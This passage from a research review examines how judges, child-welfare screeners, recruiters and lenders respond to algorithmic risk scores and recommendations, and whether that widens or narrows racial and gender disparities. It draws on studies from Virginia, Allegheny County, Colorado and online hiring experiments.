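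The Virginia data allow a rough check on the second of these. Black defendants' sentences were 27 per cent longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score. The difference fell to about 12 per cent when Stevenson and Doleac accounted for the sentence the guidelines recommended and the judge who decided the case. They then added a prediction of reoffending that used race as an input. This should have removed much of the remaining difference if judges were using race only to predict reoffending, and doing so accurately, but the difference barely changed. The remaining possible explanations are prejudice, exaggerated beliefs about risk of the kind that Gillis and colleagues describe, and facts missing from the data.

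Those missing facts could justify the difference if they helped judges identify riskier defendants. Ho found that about 14 per cent of defendants reoffended when the tool and the judge both favoured an alternative punishment, compared with nearly 26 per cent when the tool favoured one and the judge chose incarceration. Ho reads this as a reason to follow the tool, but the judges may have been right about who was riskier. Jail itself probably did not cause the higher figure, because Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Judges also had room to improve on the tool, which was weak. Given one person who later reoffended and one who did not, it gave the higher score to the one who reoffended only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

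Private information could therefore explain the racial difference, but only if judges learned unfavourable things about black defendants more often than about white defendants with the same score, and also interpreted them correctly. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did not interpret such information well. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants had no private information, yet their responses still differed by the defendant's race.

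Differences in goals explain the results for young defendants better than the results for race. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old will override a high score deliberately, not because they misjudged the risk. But no accepted sentencing principle makes race a reason for a harsher sentence. Goals may still matter indirectly, including those of people other than the judge. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes pretrial officers who override a tool's recommendations for personal, professional and organisational reasons, so some of the racial difference in overrides may arise before a case reaches the judge.

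Fear of blame probably explains a good part of why judges respond to recommendations. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger or lose an election, while nobody can show that a person in jail would have behaved well. Albright reasons that if a recommendation only conveyed information, it should make no difference to judges who already knew the risk band, but it should matter if it lets them share the blame with the legislature. The clearest test is people accused of misdemeanours with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious. The share of them who avoided money bail rose by about 15 points, from 66 per cent, although the label can have told judges almost nothing new.

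Sentencing also changed unexpectedly after Virginia adopted a separate tool for sex offenders. The state designed the tool only to permit longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet incarceration rates and average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism for being lenient.

Blame could produce a racial difference if judges expect a harsher reaction when a black defendant they released commits a crime. None of these studies tests that directly. The nearest evidence is from Angelova and colleagues, who studied how judges' decisions changed after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The weaker judges became much more likely to jail low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. The effect was concentrated among defendants who resembled the typical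 person arrested for such crimes. Fear of blame or a mistake about risk could explain this, and either would affect some groups more than others.

The best response depends on why judges override advice unevenly. If the main cause is concern about blame, a clear recommendation from the legislature may help more than a better score. Group-aware information would probably help only if the cause is exaggerated beliefs. Some evidence from child protection suggests that uneven overriding is not inevitable.

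## Whether caseworkers narrowed racial gaps in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient advice more often for black defendants, but when Allegheny's workers departed from their tool, they left a smaller racial gap than the scores alone would have produced. One group of researchers concludes that the workers reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations, while another concludes that using the tool reduced disparities in the workers' own decisions.

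The tool does not take race as an input, but none of the studies compares it with a version that does, so they do not directly test a fairness intervention.

### A score, a default and a supervisor

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Workers can choose whether to investigate other reports, which mostly allege neglect. A call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in county records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses hundreds of facts about the people named in the report, such as earlier contact with child services, courts and jails, to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. If several children live in the home, the screener sees only the highest score. Until November 2018, the tool also predicted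 whether someone would report the child again, and displayed the higher of the two scores.

When the removal score is 18 or more, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can override it. Supervisors did so in a fifth to a third of cases, depending on how researchers counted. In 2018 the county added a weaker default against investigating some low-scoring reports. For reports in between, the score is only advice. The investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

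### Workers compared with the tool alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool scored at 15 or more, and nobody else. In the reports from August 2016 to May 2018 where workers had a choice, the county would have investigated 71 per cent of the black children and 51 per cent of the white children under this policy, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who could see the scores, investigated 61.8 and 52.8 per cent, a gap of 9 points.

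Workers disagreed with the tool in both directions and for both groups. They declined to investigate 22.3 per cent of all black children and 17.6 per cent of all white children despite high scores. The totals imply that they also investigated about 13 per cent of all black children and 19 per cent of all white children despite scores below 15. Together, these decisions lowered the investigation rate for black children by 9 points and raised it for white children by 2.

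To find out why, the researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Workers said they judged the whole report and the score did not properly reflect the current allegation. In one case, a child already in custody had a score of 20, and the worker saw no use in investigating the family. Workers also thought the tool scored families who relied on public services too high, since private therapy, for example, does not appear in county records. Because black families have more contact with public agencies on average, discounting that contact would shrink the racial gap even if a worker never thought about race.

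Five workers said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One was reviewing the case of a white boy who needed nine root canals, and believed the boy's race was the reason the dentist had not reported the neglect. Others said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Workers also consulted one another about difficult reports, which may have curbed individual biases. These explanations are plausible, but the workers gave them three years after the decisions in the data, and after the researchers had shown them statistics on the gap.

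In April 2022, the county sent the researchers corrected data, with fewer errors in identifying individual children and better rules for excluding reports where workers had no choice. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the new results in an *Extended Analysis*. The racial gap was still smaller for workers with the tool (7.1 points) than for the tool alone (17.9 points), but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent, judged by later removals and new reports. In the second, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 per cent. The researchers no longer think their data can show which is more accurate.

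The correction also weakened one reason for using 15 as the cut-off, that it led to about as many investigations as the workers made. In the corrected data, following the tool alone would have meant investigating about 59 per cent of the black and white children combined, while the workers investigated 47 per cent. But a much stricter policy of investigating only the cases with a default would still have left a gap of 11.7 points. So the finding that workers were more even-handed than the tool does not seem to depend on the cut-off, although the size of the difference does.

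### Workers compared with earlier years

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, asked instead whether the gap shrank after the tool arrived. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, all of a kind that workers could decline to investigate. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 points more likely to investigate a report involving a black child than one involving only white children. The effect of the tool is then

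effect = gap after the tool − gap before the tool = 7.6 − 10.9 = −3.3 points.

The racial gap fell by nearly a third. Among reports with similar allegations, family characteristics and risk scores, the gap started smaller, at 6.4 points, and fell by 3.1. Most of the change came from high-risk reports. For scores of 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2, probably because of the default. The tool also seems to have reduced the gaps of the workers who had the largest ones, since the 29 screeners who handled enough calls in both periods became more alike.

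Attributing the fall to the tool assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. This assumption would be wrong if a separate campaign against racial bias reduced the gap that year, or if an opioid epidemic changed reports about white families more than reports about black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues account for the type of allegation and find no consistent trend in the gap before the tool. But the gap was already unusually small in the quarter just before adoption. It then fell in the year of adoption and later widened again, although the improvement among high-risk reports lasted.

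They could use a stronger design for home removals, because the law had always required investigation of abuse reports, so the tool could not affect whether those were investigated. They measured the change in the racial gap in removals within three months for neglect reports, and subtracted the change for abuse reports. The gap fell by about 1.8 percentage points for neglect reports and 0.1 for abuse reports, so they attribute a fall of 1.7 points, about half the earlier gap, to the tool. This estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Again, the change was mainly among high-risk reports.

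A smaller gap could still be harmful if workers missed more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a case as missed if workers declined to investigate and the child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent of reports involving black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent of reports involving white children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation, which they counted as unnecessary, fell by 18 per cent in both groups. By an alternative measure, investigations that were not followed by foster care fell by 4 per cent in both groups, but they became more common among high-risk reports.

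Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract with the county. They disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a company that sells data consulting. These ties are a reason to want independent replication, particularly because the estimates have changed. In a 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that the gap among the highest-risk reports had fallen by 83 per cent, based on an earlier draft that used data from a later period. In the 2026 article, the fall is 65 per cent.

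### Two baselines in one county

The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compare the joint decisions with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with people alone. The table gives the racial gap in investigations, in percentage points.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Stapleton and colleagues | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 11.3 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
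| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 20.0 | 17.9 | – |
| Workers with the tool | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

A tool with a larger racial gap than the workers' can still reduce theirs if they follow it for white families they had overlooked and otherwise decide as before. Suppose the county receives 1,000 reports about black families and 1,000 about white families, and 350 of the first and 200 of the second get high scores. Without the tool, workers investigate 40 per cent of low-scoring reports in both groups, but 80 per cent of high-scoring reports about black families and 50 per cent of those about white families. That makes 540 and 420 investigations, a gap of 12 points. Investigating only the high-scoring reports would leave a gap of 15 points. If the county instead made investigation the default for high scores, and this raised the rate for high-scoring white families to 80 per cent and changed nothing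 else, there would be 540 and 480 investigations, a gap of 6 points.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool-only policy is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. That objection is sound if the question is whether to adopt the tool. Cheng and colleagues used that policy as their baseline because critics feared that the county might automate the decisions to save money. Their comparison is more useful for a county considering automation or stricter limits on overrides.

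The 20-point gap supports relying on human review, though less firmly than it first appears. The workers may have carried on as before and paid the score little attention, in which case they avoided the tool's disparity without correcting it. Cheng and colleagues accept this possibility. The 3.3-point fall also gives weaker support than it first appears to using models to correct human decisions, because much of it seems to come from the default. The default is a rule about who must approve an override, and a county could attach such a rule to an ordinary checklist.

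The size of that fall is also uncertain. In the corrected data of Stapleton and colleagues, the gap fell only from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Their data covered only 2015 to 2018 and counted children, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports. The evidence that workers with the tool were more even-handed than the tool alone is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became much more even-handed than they had been before it.

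### When the screen displayed the wrong score

A software fault provides better evidence that screeners did more than ignore the score. For many months after the launch, the system wrongly read some facts about families as zero, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or, less often, too high. Most errors were small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the displayed scores with the correct ones, which the screeners never saw.

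Workers responded to the tool by investigating more high-risk and fewer low-risk reports, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent. But their decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the workers were often right to be suspicious. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. When the screen wrongly showed investigation as the default, they still investigated 57 per cent of the time.

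Screeners could catch these errors because they could read the correct facts in the same county records. They had also learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that workers hired after the launch followed the score more closely than senior colleagues did, but found no evidence that they were worse at compensating for the fault.

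This is encouraging for human review, but workers would not find a bias in the records by checking those same records. If neighbours report black families too readily, the extra reports affect the score and also appear in the file that a worker would use to check it. Workers would have to know about the bias from another source, as some whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed believed they did.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked for the racial pattern in overrides that researchers had seen in the courts. Among reports whose correct score called for an investigation, the investigation rate rose for both black and white children after the tool was introduced, slightly more for white children. Workers therefore did not follow the tool's strictest advice more readily for black families. Cheng and Chouldechova found that workers investigated reports about black children more often than reports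 about white children at most of the displayed scores, but other features of the cases and uneven exposure to the fault accounted for the difference.

### Randomised trials of other tools

Changes over time in Allegheny could have causes other than the tool. A randomised trial largely avoids this problem. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one with 4,681 children in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home. The tool had no default and nobody had to use it, but according to meeting notes, teams consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

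Teams that couldn't see the score investigated black children far more often than other children, even when both had low scores. Teams that could see it investigated low-scoring black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. The trial included only about 170 black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Racial, ethnic, gender and income gaps in hospital visits linked to maltreatment also appeared to shrink by half or more, but these changes were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

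The effect on children's health is clearer. Children whose teams had access to the score had fewer hospital visits suggesting maltreatment, with injury admissions down by an estimated 21 per cent. The teams chose better among children with similar scores, but did not investigate more children overall or more children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits than equivalent children whose teams lacked the score, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

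Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history and freed them to consider what had changed. When teams had the score, their discussion notes were 7 per cent more likely to mention custody or other children in the family, and 6.5 per cent more likely to contain words about timing such as "new" or "prior". The health benefits occurred almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

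The county could not legally let the tool decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. In their estimates, teams with the tool did better than the tool alone on both safety and equity. Workers guarded against too many investigations of Hispanic and low-income families, and the tool reduced investigations of low-risk black children. These results give some support to both views, but the randomised comparison measured only the effect of giving teams the score.

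In a second trial, in Northampton County, supervisors handling 4,752 child referrals received a risk score alongside the usual records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. It also reports no evidence that racial disparities widened, which is weaker support for equity than a finding that they narrowed.

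### What the score predicts and who gets investigated

Critics object that these tools predict what an agency will do, which may differ from what happens to a child. Some Allegheny workers make the same point. One told Cheng and colleagues that many removals follow conflicts between parents and children, without any abuse. Another said that agency involvement itself raises the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove a child. Separated parents also sometimes report each other in retaliation. The county has since stopped predicting new reports.

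The objection also applies to the research. Rittenhouse and colleagues use foster care placement both to decide which cases workers missed and to estimate the unwarranted disparity, the gap between black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They estimate that this gap fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. If the agency removes black children in circumstances where it would leave white children at home, some of the "missed" black children were not in danger, and both measures are inaccurate.

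Defenders reply that the score also predicts harm recorded by people outside the agency. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that the highest-risk 5 per cent of Allegheny children had almost three times the injury rate of the lowest-risk half, and ten times the rate of abusive injury, self-harm and suicide. In Colorado, children in each of the main racial and ethnic groups had more hospital visits linked to maltreatment if their scores were higher. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that investigators never see the score, so the tool is unlikely to have changed how often removals are mistaken. These are good replies to the claim that the score measures only agency habits, but they do not rule out that a given score means less danger for a black child than for a white one, which matters most for the racial comparison.

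Another worry is that the gap may shrink because workers investigate more white families, as in the invented example above. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also frighten the family and lead to the child's removal. If the extra investigations help nobody, narrowing the gap this way is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise.

This seems to be part of what happened among high-risk reports. Missed cases fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool mainly added high-risk white families. In their simplest comparison across all reports, though, the investigation rate was almost unchanged for white families and about 4 percentage points lower for black families.

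Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the added investigations probably helped, because high-risk children have the most to gain and because fewer children of either race stayed in homes from which a court soon removed them. The Colorado trial gives this some support, since better-chosen investigations there were associated with fewer injuries. But the Colorado teams did not investigate more high-scoring children, so the trial does not show that Allegheny's default helped the additional white families investigated because of it.

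## Whether recruiters and lenders follow fair advice and correct biased advice

In experiments on hiring and lending, researchers can vary how biased the advice is and see how people's choices change. Researchers studying courts and child protection can rarely do this, because the agency usually has only one tool.

People may pass on a model's bias by following its advice, or keep their own bias when the advice is fair. The two biases may also compound, having a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a biased model leads a recruiter who treated men and women evenly to favour men by 8 percentage points. If the biases add up, a recruiter who already favoured men by 10 points would favour them by 18 after using the same model. If that recruiter favoured them by 25 points instead, an employer would have to worry about who uses the model as well as how biased it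 is.

### 1,411 professionals choose between applicants

The most direct test is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In the first stage, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played applicants. Each added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a measure of how well they would work. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money (worth €4.30), which grew to 300 units, and chose how much to return.

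The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models were made group-blind by leaving out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried the corrections in IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time.

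Leaving out the two inputs made the fair models less accurate. They classified 84.5 per cent of applicants correctly, compared with about 91.5 per cent for the generic models. The models only had to separate the top 30 per cent from the rest, so a model that put every applicant in the lower group would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Both accuracy figures may be too high because the researchers did not keep a separate set of applicants for testing.

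In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They could see every applicant's gender and nationality. About a third had no model, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair model that relying on it would prevent discrimination.

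Recruiters and bankers earned small amounts for choosing well. Recruiters were paid for each arithmetic problem that one of their chosen applicants had completed, and bankers received the money that one of their borrowers had returned. On average, recruiters earned €6.00 and bankers €4.40. The applicants' pay also depended on these decisions.

The professionals followed neither model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation from either model. But those with a model earned no more than those without, so the fair model's lower accuracy made little practical difference.

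The advice still changed which applicants they favoured. The table compares applicants who were alike in age, education, income and interview score.

| Model | Men or women | Germans or Italians |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair | No detectable preference | Favoured Germans |
| Generic | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Professionals who used the generic models, which strongly favoured men, ended up favouring men too, although they would have favoured women without a model. The fair model removed this gender gap, even though people could override its advice, but their own preference for Germans remained.

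The experiment does not show why the two results differ. One would expect the nationality result from Gillis and colleagues' theory, since a group-blind prediction gives people no information about the difference between groups. The professionals had rated gender as the least important characteristic, and the screen showed them that the fair model treated it as irrelevant. Seeing this may have been enough to make them drop a weak gender preference. The preference for Germans was also an average of two home biases, because German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italian ones.

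Before choosing, each professional stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered. People who said they preferred a group chose it more often, and this relationship was equally strong whether they had no model, the fair model or the generic model. The fair model therefore neither reduced nor increased the influence of personal preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues, citing Khan, had worried that unbiased predictions might give prejudiced people a more accurate starting point for discriminating. They found no sign of this, but people who barely follow a model's advice are unlikely to show such an effect.

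The paper's conclusion goes further, describing professionals as overriding the fair model to suit their own preferences and following the generic model more often when it agreed with them. But people who ignored both models would show the same pattern. Someone who always prefers German applicants will agree more often with a model biased toward them than with a fair one. Comparing the three conditions gives better evidence of how the advice affected decisions.

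EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, because professionals followed the generic model no less than the fair one even when warned that it might discriminate. Interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment suggest a reason. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model.

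### People who choose almost exactly as the model does

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. Their 528 participants were Americans recruited online, not professional recruiters. Each screened fictional candidates' CVs four times, for jobs drawn from a set of 16 that included housekeeper and nurse practitioner. They received $8.65 for about 25 minutes.

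In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates. Four were qualified and had CVs of similar quality. Two of these four were white, and two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

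Participants had no advice in the first round, and in the others they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Moderately biased advice favoured either white or non-white candidates about three-quarters of the time. The researchers took this rate from three real language models, which favoured white candidates about that often when ranking CVs. Severely biased advice recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other.

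The table shows how often participants picked mostly white candidates, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

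Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from the model's. They resisted the advice a little only when the bias was severe, and their choices were then 9 to 15 points less skewed than the model's.

This is the clearest case of a model's bias passing to people who had shown none. It can't test whether people stay biased when the model is fair, because these participants had no detectable bias to begin with. For people like them, correcting the model may be nearly all that is needed.

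Participants who called the advice poor quality were only partly protected from its bias. When the model always favoured non-white candidates, their chance of picking mostly white candidates for high-status jobs still fell by 44.6 per cent.

Wilson and colleagues also gave everyone an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. People who took it before screening CVs were up to 13 per cent more likely than those who took it afterwards to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, for example Black candidates for high-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect depended on the status of the job, and there was no clear sign that the test made people less likely to follow biased advice. People's scores did not help to predict their choices.

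Several differences between the two experiments could explain why the American participants copied the model while the Commission's professionals mostly ignored it. The American participants were choosing among four CVs that were about equally good, so the recommendation was an easy way to break the tie. The professionals had just written down their own preferences, and their pay depended on the applicants' performance. They also knew how the model treated gender and nationality, whereas the American participants did not know that the study was about bias. Real recruiters often have many similar CVs and little time, as in the American experiment, but they also have experience and something to lose. How much a model's bias affects decisions therefore probably varies a great deal between workplaces.

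### Fairer lists and the people who pick from them

When a model draws up a shortlist for a recruiter, one proposed correction is to balance the list by gender. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, tested this with more than 4,900 online workers across 14 professions, about 300 people for each. Participants read eight fictional profiles and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned male and female names to the profiles so that women made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the candidates. Participants earned $15 an hour and had no stake in the result.

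If gender plays no part when participants choose four candidates from a list of four women and four men, about 1.4 per cent of participants should choose all four women, because that is one of 70 possible selections. For plumbers, orthopaedic surgeons and software engineers, the mix of women and men recommended matched chance once the list was balanced. Women are rare in these occupations, at 3.5, 5.3 and 19.3 per cent of the workforce respectively.

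The results were different for gynaecologists and nannies. Sixteen per cent of participants chose four women as gynaecologists, and women received 60 per cent of all recommendations for that job and 58 per cent for nannies. The preference for women came mainly from female participants, and no mix of candidates removed it, so a human bias remained after the list had become fair. Employers may not need to worry about this bias, since participants said that a friend would prefer a female doctor for gynaecological care.

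In the professions where balancing worked, participants had no overall preference, so removing the skew from the list was enough without correcting anyone's prejudice. In some of these professions, men and women had opposite preferences that cancelled out, so a company whose recruiters are mostly of one gender might get a less balanced result.

Reordering a list is a milder correction than changing who is on it. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020), 1,079 online workers acted as employers and picked four people, in order, from lists of seven men and three women. The candidates' ratings and experience came from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. The participants earned 70 cents plus a 15-cent bonus, which they believed depended on a company hiring someone they recommended.

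One group of participants saw TaskRabbit's own ranking, which put most of the women in the bottom half. Another saw a random order. A third saw a fair ranking, which moved the women up to second, fourth and sixth place. The table shows women's share of the choices, which would be about 30 per cent if employers ignored gender and rank and the candidates were equally good.

| Job and choice | TaskRabbit ranking | Random order | Fair ranking |
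|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving, all four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing, all four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair ranking helped women in every row. It helped most with first choices, which matters if an employer hires only one person. But a random order also helped, so much of the gain came from removing TaskRabbit's ranking.

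Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works less well where employers have a persistent gender preference, as they do for moving work. Their results only partly support this. Women's share of all four choices remained lowest for moving, but their share of first choices rose most there, because TaskRabbit's ranking had placed them so far below men.

The effect of the correction also depended on the women's qualifications. It helped most when the women's profiles were similar to the men's but TaskRabbit had ranked them lower. When the women had completed far fewer jobs, employers often passed over them whatever their rank. When the women had better profiles, employers already chose them often, and the new order changed little.

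Some participants also made corrections themselves. In about 12 per cent of a sample of longer written comments, participants said they had tried to balance men and women. Others admitted favouring one gender for one job and making up for it in the next. An employer who already balances their choices may need less help from the ranking, or may make less effort to balance them when given a fairer list.

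### Students who turn down debiased advice

In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested a correction to a system that recommends college majors. The system describes each user with a list of numbers, p, based on what they like on Facebook. The researchers found the direction v that leads from the average man to the average woman, and removed that part of each user's description:

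p′ = p − (p · v)v.

If a user's description is (3, 4) and the gender direction is (1, 0), the corrected description is (0, 4). The system then recommends majors without using the part that most separates men from women. The uncorrected version recommended majors based on what others of the same gender had studied. It suggested computer science only to men, while the corrected version suggested it to men and women about equally often.

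The researchers randomly assigned nearly all of 202 students at an American university to either the uncorrected system or the corrected one. Each student received three suggestions and said whether they would consider them. A yes counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and a no as 0. The average score was 0.372 for the uncorrected system and 0.279 for the corrected one. The only reward was a chance to win a $50 gift card, and just 18 per cent of the students were still open to suggestions about their major.

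The later journal version, *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, attributes part of the difference to students avoiding majors they associated with the other gender. Students gave those majors an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.364 for majors they associated with their own gender. The aversion came from the men, who gave average scores of 0.145 to majors they associated with women and 0.467 to majors they associated with men. The women's scores showed little difference.

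This can explain only a small part of the result. Twenty-five per cent of the corrected system's suggestions went against the student's gender in this sense, compared with 15 per cent of the uncorrected system's. Ten more such suggestions in every hundred, each scoring about 0.13 lower, would reduce the average by 0.013, whereas the actual difference was 0.093.

A flaw in the comparison may explain some of the rest. Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) point out in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* that the corrected system also left out a term for each major's popularity. Students may have rejected its suggestions because they were obscure. Krause and colleagues ran a new experiment with two systems that were more alike and a correction they had tested more thoroughly. The 762 German-speaking participants rated suggestions for adult education courses.

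On average, they again preferred the uncorrected suggestions, but this time only the women showed the preference. Krause and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that women made up 74 per cent of the people in the training data. The cause of the average preference for gendered advice remains unclear.

The students in these experiments were choosing for themselves, so a woman who turned down a suggestion to study engineering was not discriminating against anyone. A recruiter who rejects a recommended woman may be. The experiments still show that a correction can lose some of its effect because people like the corrected advice less.

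### Whether the two biases do more than add up

The Commission's experiment is the best evidence on whether a model's bias and its users' bias amplify each other, because it measured the professionals' preferences before they saw any advice. Their stated preferences had no more effect with the model than without it. When a professional who preferred men used a generic model that also favoured men, the two biases therefore added together but did not amplify each other. If that holds generally, correcting a model helps about as much whether or not its users are prejudiced, although it doesn't remove their own prejudice.

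Sühr and colleagues repeated their experiment with the candidates' genders swapped and their profiles otherwise unchanged, so that three men competed against seven women. In the set where the minority candidates had much less experience, fair ranking raised women's share of the choices for moving jobs from 16.5 to 18.4 per cent when women were the minority, and men's share from 15.3 to 23.3 per cent when men were. The correction seemed to work better for men, whom employers associate with moving furniture. However, this was a single comparison in an exploratory analysis, and they found no significant difference overall in how much the ranking helped men and women.

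*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest apparent case of compounding. Online workers saw eight real biographies with the names hidden, four of people in one occupation, such as surgeon, and four of people in a similar one, such as physician. They had to pick the four from the first occupation. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of three models, none of them corrected for bias: a simple model based on which words appear, a neural network, or a program that chose at random.

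The researchers measured bias as the percentage of women correctly identified minus the percentage of men. For surgeons, people alone had a bias of −6 points, which favoured men but was not statistically significant. The bias was −16 points both for the word-based model alone and for people who used it.

People with the model replaced some of their own judgments with the model's, so one would expect their gap to fall between the −6 for people alone and the model's −16, rather than equal the sum of −22. People alone identified 61 per cent of surgeons, the model 82 per cent, and people with the model 74 per cent, which is about 62 per cent of the way from people's accuracy to the model's. If the gap had moved equally far, it would have been about −12. Peng and colleagues made this comparison for surgeons, and the last column below extends it to paralegals.

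| Occupation and model | People alone | Model alone | People with model | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, word-based | −6 | −16 | −16 | −12 |
| Surgeon, neural network | −6 | −7 | −3 | −6 |
| Surgeon, random | −6 | −4 | −13 | −6 |
| Paralegal, word-based | 9 | 23 | 15 | 17 |
| Paralegal, neural network | 9 | 11 | 3 | 10 |

In the first row, the gap was 4 points wider than expected, which looks like compounding but could easily be chance. With random recommendations, which had no real bias to pass on, the gap for surgeons exceeded the expected gap by even more. For paralegals, the word-based model produced a slightly smaller gap than expected.

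The experiment shows that two models can pass on their bias to different degrees even when the screen looks the same. When the word-based model was wrong about a surgeon task, people accepted its answer 81 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the neural network and 56 per cent for random advice. The researchers suggest that people find a simple model's reasoning easier to recognise, although participants saw only its recommendations. People also made more accurate decisions with the word-based model than with the neural network, even though the network was better at identifying surgeons on its own. An employer that gave its staff the neural network because it was the more accurate model could therefore end up with decisions that were less biased but also less accurate.

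## Whether accurate assistance helps every group equally

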